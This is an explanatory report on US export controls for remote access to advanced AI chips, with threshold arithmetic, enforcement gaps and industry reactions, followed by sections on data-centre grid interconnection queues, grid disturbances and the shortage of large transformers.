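The central clause is an end-use control, so whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the buyer will do with the product. An exporter needs one if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides significant compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

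The clause leaves the 2009 opinion in place, so renting out compute is still not an export in itself, though Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old exception. BIS regulates the rental through the chips, which the provider has to acquire and which remain subject to US law after they leave the country.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, lists the products the rule covers, which are the AI chips and servers that already needed a licence for China, along with related software and technology. Many export rules stop applying when American parts make up only a small share of a foreign product. This one has no such minimum, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by building an American chip into its own server.

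BIS will decide applications case by case, including one from a Malaysian company that rents H200s to a Chinese internet company. The Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial, so the rule is less strict about renting than about owning, at least on paper. How much less strict it is in practice will depend on BIS's first decisions.

### How many chips the threshold allows

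Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the total processing performance of all the chips together. To find the number of chips, one divides by the TPP of a single chip. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as an H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
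| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

NVIDIA sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so 334 chips fill about 4.6 racks. The chips in these racks run slightly faster than B200s in ordinary servers. NVIDIA rates a rack at 720 petaFLOPS at 4 bits without sparsity, or 40,000 TPP per chip, which lowers the threshold to about 4.2 racks. Either way, an operator can provide four racks to a Chinese customer without a licence, but not five.

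The threshold is fixed, so the rule will tighten as chips get faster, even if no one amends it. Adding a second rack of Rubin chips is enough to exceed it. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 86 Rubin chips need about 215 kilowatts, or roughly 0.2% of the power of a 100-megawatt site.

The limit is low for a company that wants to train a leading model, but it still allows serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic. On 757 H100s, just under the threshold, the same training would take about five months:

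2,788,000 hours ÷ 757 chips ≈ 3,680 hours ≈ 153 days

A small laboratory could manage with that, but a company competing with the best American models could not, because it needs far more compute for each model and also has to run many experiments while developing it.

### Linked sites and new customers

The rule adds up the compute at linked data centres so that an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

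The control also covers changes after delivery. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s to rent to local banks, loses those customers a year later and wants to rent the chips to a company in Beijing. The operator then needs a licence, even though no chip moves. Otherwise, an operator could get chips by listing acceptable customers and switch to others later. The rule applies to whoever has the chips, including a second-hand buyer that had no part in the original export.

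### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same national security threat as advanced AI models.

This exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can do both jobs. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models. An operator that rents it 5,000 chips for recommendations would have to know what the chips are running, and ByteDance could switch them to language models overnight. Cloud customers generally don't want their supplier to inspect their work, so the operator may have to rely on little more than the customer's promise in the contract.

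### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This applies whatever the customer's nationality, so a Malaysian hospital group that orders controlled chips for its own use needs a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

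Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are excluded from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the exporter files reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor while a local competitor waits for a licence. The exclusion covers only that requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of those chips to a Chinese company. American cloud companies still gain an advantage in the region, and local customers in a hurry may well move to them.

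The government says it chose these countries because they pose "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of this risk. It also asks whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have done more than a new licence requirement.

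Some outside evidence supports part of the list. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 1.75 to 2.5 kilowatts each, that would be roughly 600,000 to 860,000 chips. They also point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, the gap shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but it proves little else on its own. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

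These prices are not evidence about Brazil. SemiAnalysis also believes that the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States. If so, licences for five other countries will not address much of the smuggling.

A smaller part of the rule makes it harder for a Chinese company that loses its rented chips to order its own through a subsidiary in Singapore. A chip factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer that lacks official approval must presume that the processor is a controlled data-centre chip until there is evidence to the contrary. The rule reduces the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries subject to a licence requirement.

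### What has happened since

NVIDIA reacted within a week. It told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers whose orders were already in progress about the halt. It was unclear whether it was temporary. One executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the same report, *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

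So far, the clearest effect has been on companies in Southeast Asia, including some with no Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have paused loans for related projects and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The total combines delays and cancellations, which have very different consequences. If BIS issues licences quickly, much of this business could resume.

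Existing rentals can continue until 17 February 2027, so it is too early to see how the rule affects Chinese AI development. The effect on a developer will depend on how much of its compute it rents abroad. If a laboratory rented half its compute abroad and lost all its overseas chips, the gap between its releases would double, for example from six months to a year. This assumes that every release takes the same amount of compute and that nothing else slows the laboratory down.

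The rule restricts access but does not end it. The laboratory's suppliers can apply for licences, and any of them can provide compute below the threshold without one. The laboratory might also find more efficient training methods or get more chips inside China, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

### Can the rule be enforced?

A supplier can comply only if it knows who its customer is. Chinese ownership can run through several companies, and a developer that wants to hide its identity can rent through a reseller in a third country. Bureaucracy Times notes that operators must now find out who ultimately uses their capacity as well as who pays for it. The government requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This should work reasonably well for large, established operators,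 which have a lot to lose, but it will work less well for a small operator set up for a single customer.

Splitting the work among sites is the more technical way around the rule. Ten separate sites with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 chips without any site exceeding the threshold. This would not help a customer train a model across the sites, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the network for doing so would make the sites count as linked. It could help a customer serve users, because each request can go to whichever site is free and the sites need not communicate. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and run them overseas, which would fit this weakness in the rule.

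The provision on linked sites also depends on someone being able to see the links. A customer could rent from ten unrelated operators and connect the sites itself over the internet. Each operator would see only its own modest rental and would not know about the other nine. The slow connections would make training inefficient, but a developer with no better option might accept that.

Enforcement also takes staff, and BIS already struggles to keep track of chips after export. The most promising technical check, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a signal, cannot detect forbidden rentals because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Investigators would need billing records, company registers and network logs, most of them in other countries.

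The US government hopes to get help from those countries by threatening them. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and tougher controls on chips. Singapore has responded cautiously, without promising to enforce the American rule. Two of its ministries said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that they were consulting companies about the effect on business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

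Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster writes that it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that built such a site could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that cloud computing was outside the regulations. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. That is a fair argument for closing the gap from now on, but a much weaker one for penalising companies that followed the agency's published advice.

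### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that never leaves the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The strictest American controls on remote use therefore apply to chips outside America, where those controls are hardest to enforce.

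The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this by giving BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips, wherever they are. BIS would no longer have to rely on a shipment or a change of use. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) note that the House has passed the bill and think this or a similar measure is likely to advance. They support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. In early December the bill was still not law, although the annual defence bill may require licences for remote access anyway.

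A statute would also settle part of the legal dispute, because operators could no longer argue that the export regulations don't cover cloud computing. But an operator could still rent chips to a shell company in Singapore without knowing who is behind it.

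## Why does a data centre wait years for a grid connection?

A developer with chips and the right to use them still needs electricity. Connecting a large electricity user to the grid, called interconnection, involves engineering studies, contracts and construction. A house can get power within days because the wires in its street have a few kilowatts to spare. Few places have enough spare power for a large data centre. ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, equates 75 megawatts with the peak-hour demand of 18,750 homes, so a 500-megawatt site needs as much power as about 125,000 homes.

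### From application to first power

The developer applies to the local utility, stating the site, the peak demand and the date of each stage. In much of the United States, the utility studies the request with a grid operator, an organisation that runs the high-voltage network and the power market for many utilities.

Engineers then model the grid with the data centre added and look for equipment that would overload. They have to assume that any one line or transformer may be out of service. Suppose two lines of 600 megawatts each feed an area that uses 500 megawatts, and a developer wants to add 300. Together the lines can carry 1,200 megawatts, well above the new total of 800. But if one fails, the other can carry only 600, leaving the area 200 megawatts short. The utility therefore has to build a third line, even though the first two would be enough almost every day of the year.

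The applicant pays for the studies. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee for its main large-load study and takes a $100,000 deposit. It takes another $200,000 if engineers must also simulate how the site's electronics behave over fractions of a second. These terms appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states.

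The studies produce a list of upgrades and their costs. The applicant normally pays for the line and substation that serve it alone. Upgrades deeper in the network also help other customers, so utilities often spread the cost over everyone's bills. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in the zone of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment, or about $1.2 million per megawatt. Buckeye's members help pay for this investment, so the cooperative has an interest in drawing attention to it.

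Next, the utility and the customer sign an interconnection agreement. The utility agrees to build the upgrades, and the customer pays in advance or posts security in case it drops out. Construction then begins, but it can be delayed by land rights or by transformers that take years to arrive. Finally, the utility tests the connection and switches it on, often in stages.

Sometimes the grid connection is ready before the rest of the site. NERC (2026), which writes reliability standards for North America, published ERCOT's February figures for sites that had gone through its large-load process. Sites totalling 5,728 megawatts were operating, and another 3,058 megawatts had permission to energise but were not yet running. About a third of the approved capacity was therefore waiting for something other than permission.

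The sequence takes years because most of the steps must happen one after another. At PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., the studies alone take about two years. Getting from buying land to delivering a data centre sometimes takes more than four years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

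### Too few wires or too few power stations

A grid may lack the wires to bring power to the site, or the power stations to supply everyone when demand is highest. A developer can sometimes avoid a shortage of wires by choosing another site, because the shortage is local, but a shortage of generation affects the whole region, so moving the site 50 kilometres does not help.

Grid operators measure spare generation by the reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds expected peak demand. They need it because power stations break down, often in the same weather that raises demand. On 2 July 2026 PJM recorded a preliminary peak demand of 168,158 megawatts, the highest in its history. Hanson reports in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that 18,100 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out of service that day. The lost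 capacity equalled about 11% of the peak.

A developer told that "the grid is full" needs to know whether the problem is a shortage of generation or an overloaded line. A new power station may not help if the line to the site is overloaded, and building a new line won't relieve a shortage of generation.

### The Texas queue and Senate Bill 6

Connection requests can pile up when they cost little to make, as they have in Texas. On 26 March 2026 ERCOT was tracking about 410 gigawatts of requests from large loads, some 87% of them data centres. That was 178 gigawatts more than at the end of 2025, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). The large-load queue was almost five times the Texas grid's record peak, which stood at 85.5 gigawatts as of June.

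Much of this demand will never appear. A developer that hasn't settled on a site can apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. Others hope to sell land for more once it has a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 of the 410 gigawatts as phantom demand. They work for a firm that sells its own data-centre forecasts, and outsiders cannot check the estimate project by project. Their estimate still leaves 99 gigawatts of demand they consider real, which is more than the state's record peak.

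Speculative requests delay real ones because engineers have to study both. Until 2026, ERCOT and the utilities studied projects one at a time, and each study assumed that earlier projects would go ahead. If an earlier project withdrew, later studies might have to be redone. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* describes a system built for 40 to 50 projects that was struggling with 225 new requests.

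The state legislature responded by passing Senate Bill 6 in 2025. For loads of 75 megawatts or more, the law requires developers to prove that they control their site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000. They must also cut their use of grid power when ERCOT orders it in an emergency (mandatory curtailment). According to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026), the law also aims to protect ordinary customers from paying for lines to projects that are never built.

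The fee is probably the weakest of these filters, since it comes to only $100,000 for a one-gigawatt campus that will cost billions. Requiring proof of site control should filter out more requests, because holding land in ten places at once is expensive.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings began to slow once the law introduced these filters. ERCOT's totals only partly support this. The queue grew by about 28 gigawatts between late March and mid-June, far less than in the first quarter, but the categories in ERCOT's July count add up to 498 gigawatts. The detailed interconnection standard was still a proposal in April, according to UT Austin's *UT Symposium on Large Loads Report, Phase 3*, so any slowdown that spring was partly a response to rules that developers expected.

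ERCOT has also stopped studying large projects one by one. Its first combined study, Batch Zero, covers every project that had a qualifying earlier study and sent in a technical model by 10 July 2026. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave state legislators this preliminary count:

| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, as load to which ERCOT will allocate capacity | 127 | 114 |
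| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Left out for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Left out for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

ERCOT left out about 59% of the requested power. The projects without a qualifying study average 870 megawatts each, twice the size of the base-load projects. This fits the suspicion that the largest announced projects are often the least likely to be built.

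The roughly 205 gigawatts that remain are still 2.4 times the record peak. ERCOT will allocate a number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032 to every project that needs an allocation, and many will surely get less than they asked for, or get it later. LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial tracker that draws on ERCOT's board papers, lists 9 April 2027 as the results date. A project keeps its allocation only if it then signs an interconnection agreement and makes the required financial commitments. Work on the next batch should begin around June 2027, according to the tracker, so a well-funded developer that applied in August 2026 must wait most of a year before anyone studies its request.

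The queue also distorts grid planning. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put the 2032 peak at 367,790 megawatts, more than four times the record. Large loads accounted for over 250,000 megawatts of that. If ERCOT planned lines for all of it, Texans could pay for many lines that nobody uses. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT considered scaling requests down to match the share of past projects that had connected. ERCOT instead recommended using the projects that qualify for the Batch Zero study. This is simpler, but projects that qualify may still not be built.

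### The shortage of generation in PJM

PJM has a different problem because it has no interconnection queue for loads. Utilities tell it how much demand they expect from large customers, and it includes this in its forecast. PJM now requires utilities to ask those customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, and it looks for signed commitments before it counts demand in the near-term years (PJM, 2026). Its 2025 forecast showed peak demand growing by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them from data centres. A later forecast lowered the 2030 figure by less than one gigawatt.

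PJM secures generation through capacity auctions. Owners of power stations, and customers willing to cut their demand, promise to be available in a future year in return for a fixed payment. The latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year from June 2028. PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts and fell 6,831 short of its reliability requirement. The price reached the cap that FERC had approved, $325 per megawatt per day:

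138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion

Even at that price, the auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources, according to Utility Dive, and 208 of those came from improvements to existing plants. The shortfall was 13 times the total new resources. PJM had fallen about 6,500 megawatts short in the previous auction, its first shortfall.

In a shortfall, PJM would run with smaller reserves and more risk, according to its explanation reported by the American Public Power Association, but this doesn't mean there will be blackouts in 2028. The reserve margin for that year is 14.7%, against a target of 20%. In July PJM planned to ask FERC to approve a special purchase of extra supply.

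PJM has little power to make data centres wait until there is enough generation for them. Its independent market monitor wanted large loads to queue until the capacity and lines were in place, but FERC denied the monitor's complaint, RTO Insider reported. PJM's board preferred to let new loads connect if they brought their own generation or accepted curtailment. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October 2026, finding that curtailing loads without matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). For now, if data centres connect faster than power stations do, all of PJM's customers share the added risk.

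### New connections in Dublin

Ireland has gone further in making data centres provide their own power supply. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office, and many of them are around Dublin. EirGrid, the national grid operator, largely stopped offering new connections to data centres in that area and expected the restriction to last until about 2028.

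In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, set new terms for connecting data centres to the grid. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand on request. After a transition of several years, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly use with additional renewable electricity produced in Ireland. The grid companies still consider whether the local grid has room.

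The first condition resembles the "bring your own new capacity" idea that FERC rejected for PJM. Ireland could impose it because one national regulator sets connection policy, whereas in the United States FERC shares authority with the states. The Irish terms protect other customers better, but they make a small developer pay for a power station before it can sell any computing, and generation that can run on request usually burns gas.

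### What FERC decided in 2026

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider a single national procedure for connecting large loads. FERC chose regional rules instead, and on 18 June 2026 it ordered six grid operators either to defend their existing terms or to propose better ones. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) contrasts this choice with the national rule the Energy Department wanted. The orders do not cover most of Texas, because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority.

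In its order to PJM, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. FERC wants clear steps for applications and studies, and a standard agreement that makes the customer responsible for upgrade costs. It also wants new services for customers willing to limit their use of the grid, and terms for power stations built close to a large load. It told PJM to disturb existing commercial arrangements as little as possible.

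FERC had already accepted one such service. Under rules for SPP that it approved on 5 June, a large load can connect before the grid upgrades it needs are finished and draw power whenever it is available, for up to seven years. The load must arrange permanent supply in that time. Customers choose this service, whereas PJM's October plan would have imposed curtailment on loads without matching generation. FERC has been readier to approve interruption that customers agree to, though other differences may also have mattered.

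The grid operators replied to FERC on 16 November. PJM's proposal would study loads and power stations together and cut the study time from two years to one. It would also offer interim service while upgrades are built. PJM (2026) asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Other operators concentrated on flexible load, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

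Studying new generation and new customers together is attractive because a power station next to a data centre can make some new lines unnecessary. But Miller (2026), writing for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, says PJM's plan to do this will slow down both. One project's withdrawal can indeed disrupt the others in more ways when the joint study is bigger. PJM hopes to prevent this by demanding money and proof of readiness earlier.

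Even if the plan works, it shortens only the studies. If construction takes three years, cutting the studies from two years to one reduces a project's total wait from five years to four.

The legal basis is also unsettled. States have traditionally governed how retail customers connect to the grid, but the Energy Department argued that federal law covers large loads on the transmission network. The law firm White & Case says it is unclear whether FERC's evidence, mostly from a general rulemaking, can support findings against particular operators. A court challenge could reopen the terms that developers had already used to plan their projects.

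### How the grid interrupts a running data centre

A connected data centre can lose grid power because the operator orders it off or because its own equipment reacts to a fault.

PJM came close to ordering data centres off the grid during the heat of July 2026. On 30 June the Energy Department issued an emergency order allowing utilities, as a last resort, to cut supply to data centres and other large loads with backup generators. On the evening of 2 July, PJM warned such customers around Washington, Baltimore and northern Virginia that they might have to switch to their generators within 15 minutes. Hanson reports that PJM never gave the instruction. It relied on other measures, including about 6,100 megawatts of cuts by customers that it pays to reduce demand in emergencies. If PJM had given the instruction, the affected computers could have kept running for as long as their generators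 worked and had fuel.

Three weeks later, on 22 July, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid without any instruction. At 7:56 that morning, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary explanation, given in Wharton's slides, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), is that badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Protective equipment isolated the fault within two to three cycles of the alternating current, about 33 to 50 milliseconds. It then tried several times to put the line back into service, as it should, and each attempt disturbed the voltage again.

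Data centres monitor their incoming voltage and switch to batteries and generators if it moves too far from normal. About 24 seconds after the fault, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts did so. This left the grid with too much power, and the voltage rose, causing another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect about a minute later. Both figures are preliminary, and their sum is slightly higher than PJM's total.

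PJM reduced the output of power stations and balanced supply and demand again within nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. No customer lost power for lack of supply, and the servers probably kept running on backup power. A larger event could push the voltage or frequency far enough to trip power stations or damage equipment. According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early.

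These events are growing. Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each. In the 2024 event, most of the load stayed off the grid for hours, although Power Magazine notes that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected only at the third voltage dip. Some backup systems count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, stay on generators until someone switches them back.

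The remedy is a ride-through rule, which sets the size and length of the disturbance a site must tolerate before it may disconnect. PJM (2026) has proposed one for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more, to take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such sites, and the July event involved more than a third of that amount. FERC has also told NERC to submit national standards by the end of 2026, but minimum ride-through levels will not follow until 2027.

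### Would flexible data centres fit sooner?

In the earlier example, two lines could supply a new 300-megawatt data centre except when one of them failed. If the data centre agreed to cut its demand by 200 megawatts whenever that happened, it could connect without a third line. The same reasoning applies to generation, because grids have enough power stations to meet demand in a few extreme hours, and many stand idle the rest of the time.

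Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much room this leaves in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 US grid regions, which cover about 95% of national peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region and assumed the load would drop whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's previous seasonal peak.

| Share of the new load's yearly energy given up | New load that fits nationwide (GW) | Equivalent hours at zero power |
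|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 44 |
| 1% | 126 | 88 |

Most cuts would be partial, so they would spread over more hours than the last column shows. At 0.25%, the new load would cut back during about 85 hours a year, averaging 1.7 hours at a time.

Accepting occasional cuts in supply in return for an earlier connection looks very favourable for a developer. Connecting one year earlier gains 8,760 hours of operation, while giving up 0.5% of operating time loses about 44 hours a year, so the cuts would take about 200 years to cancel out the gain. Interruptions do cause problems, because a training run has to save its progress and restart, and users expect an answer at any hour. But a company with several sites can move some work elsewhere, and batteries or generators can cover short interruptions.

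The national total may overstate how much new demand the grid can serve, because the study measures spare generating capacity and ignores bottlenecks in the wires. The study also assumes that each region can comfortably meet its previous peak demand, which is doubtful in PJM now that reserves are below target. At 0.5%, it finds room for about 18 gigawatts in PJM, well below the 30 gigawatts of data-centre growth in the forecast. For Texas it finds room for about 10 gigawatts, a small fraction of what Batch Zero will consider.

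Actual contracts may also offer less certainty than the study assumes. SPP's early service provides power only when it is available, so a customer cannot count on losing just a few dozen hours a year. A hyperscaler can accept that more easily than a neocloud, whose lenders want to know how many hours it can sell.

### What on-site power solves

A developer can also generate its own electricity. A site with no grid connection avoids the load study, the wait for upgrades and the regional shortage of generation. A developer that plans to connect later can run the site on its own generators until the upgrades are finished, then keep the generators as backup.

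Some developers combine the two approaches. SPP has a faster process for power stations that serve only a particular large load and are no more than two substations away from it. In PJM, a data centre that shares a connection with a power station will be able to take interim, interruptible service. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that such a site would otherwise probably have to wait until every upgrade was complete.

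A site that uses both its own power and the grid still has obligations to the grid. PJM lets customers subtract on-site generation from the demand on which they pay transmission charges, and until recently there was no limit. FERC has accepted a threshold of 50 megawatts, the National Law Review reports, so a large campus can no longer avoid most of those charges this way. In Texas, ERCOT can require a power station to supply the rest of the grid in an emergency, even if a data centre has since opened beside it. Vegas notes that this applies only to power stations that existed before September 2025. A developer that wants to avoid this risk has to build a new power station.

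Most on-site plants that can run around the clock burn gas. The developer exchanges the grid queue for a wait for turbines or fuel cells, air permits and often a pipeline. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, about which the company sent its force majeure notice, shows how this can go wrong. The site was to run entirely on its own gas plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it needs 400,000 million British thermal units of gas a day through a single new pipeline:

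400,000 million BTU a day ≈ 4.9 GW of heat

4.9 GW × 50% efficiency ≈ 2.4 GW of electricity

In April Oracle switched from turbines to fuel cells, which eased the air-permit problem, but the site still had no gas. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029 because of the pipeline. In June Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

Gas supply can also fail after a site opens. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and pipelines just as power stations needed more fuel, and millions of people lost electricity. A grid can replace part of the lost gas power with wind, solar, nuclear and coal, but a campus that depends on one pipeline needs stored fuel or a grid connection to keep its computers running when the gas stops.

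## Why are transformers and other electrical equipment scarce?

A campus needs transformers and switchgear to carry power to its servers, even if it avoids the grid queue by generating its own electricity. The utility that connects a campus to the grid needs them too. Buyers used to get transformers within months and now wait years, according to *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

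### What a large power transformer does

Power lines lose electricity as heat, and the loss rises with the square of the current. For a given amount of power, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the heat loss to a hundredth. Grids therefore use transformers to raise the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts for long-distance transmission and to lower it again near the customer.

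Inside a transformer, two copper windings share a steel core. Alternating current in the first winding magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, and the changing field produces a voltage in the second winding. The number of turns in each winding sets the ratio:

output voltage = input voltage × (turns in second winding ÷ turns in first winding)

A transformer with 1,000 turns in its first winding and 150 in its second converts 230,000 volts to 34,500. Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data centre is roughly the number of megawatts the unit can carry. A 500-megawatt site would need at least five 100-MVA transformers, and probably a spare. The largest transformers are about the size of a two-storey house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026).

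### What limits production

Manufacturers design most large transformers for one place in the grid, and each utility has its own specifications. Even the small transformers that serve streets and buildings come in more than 80,000 varieties in the United States, according to an Energy Department count cited in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026). A factory that rarely makes the same transformer twice gains little from automation and can't build ahead of orders.

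A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which only one US mill makes. On an American grid, the core's magnetic field reverses 120 times a second, and every reversal wastes a little energy. Steelmakers align the steel's crystals so that it magnetises more easily along the core, which reduces this loss. The steel can account for a quarter of a transformer's production cost, according to T&D World's *Transformative Times*. Alimento (2026), in *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain*, calls it one of the main bottlenecks.

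Transformer windings need copper wire made to exact specifications, and *Making the connection* (2025), a report by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, lists the wire's limited supply as another bottleneck. Skilled workers do much of the winding by hand, and manufacturers told the firm that they were short of technical staff. Each finished unit then goes to a test bay, where engineers apply above-normal voltages to find weak insulation. If a unit fails, it goes back for repair, which delays the bay's schedule.

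Makers could add workers and test bays if they were sure of orders. But POWER's *Transformers in 2026* points out that transformer factories are expensive and have historically earned low margins. In September 2025 Wood Mackenzie expected the US shortage of generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid, to shrink from over 700 units that year to about 140 in 2030. It expected factories to expand and government support for renewable power to decline. A company that starts planning a factory now might open it in 2029, just as the shortage eases.

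R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays* blames federal policymakers for giving manufacturers good reasons to hold off on investment. The shortage has also been profitable. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on power transformers had increased fourfold. High margins give manufacturers a reason to expand, but also let them earn well without taking the risk of expanding.

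### Lead times by type of equipment

Equipment that reporters group together as "transformers" comes from different factories and has very different lead times. Wood Mackenzie gives these averages for the second quarter of 2025, counted from receipt of the order:

| Equipment | What it does | Average lead time (weeks) | Growth in US demand, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | Raises the voltage where a power station joins the grid | 143 | 274% |
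| Power transformer | Lowers the voltage at a substation | 128 | 116% |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer | Lowers it again beside a large building | 46 | 69% |
| Switchgear | Routes current and cuts it off in a fault | 44 | 62% to 95%, depending on voltage |
| Single-phase pad-mounted transformer | Lowers it again near homes | 24 | 44% |

The two pad-mounted types are distribution transformers, which make the last reduction in voltage before the customer. Data centres use the three-phase type. Its average lead time rose from 30 to 46 weeks in one quarter, and Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of this type to grow from about 28,000 units in 2025 to 44,000 in 2030. This is worrying for data centres, although 46 weeks is still much shorter than the roughly two years it takes to construct the building.

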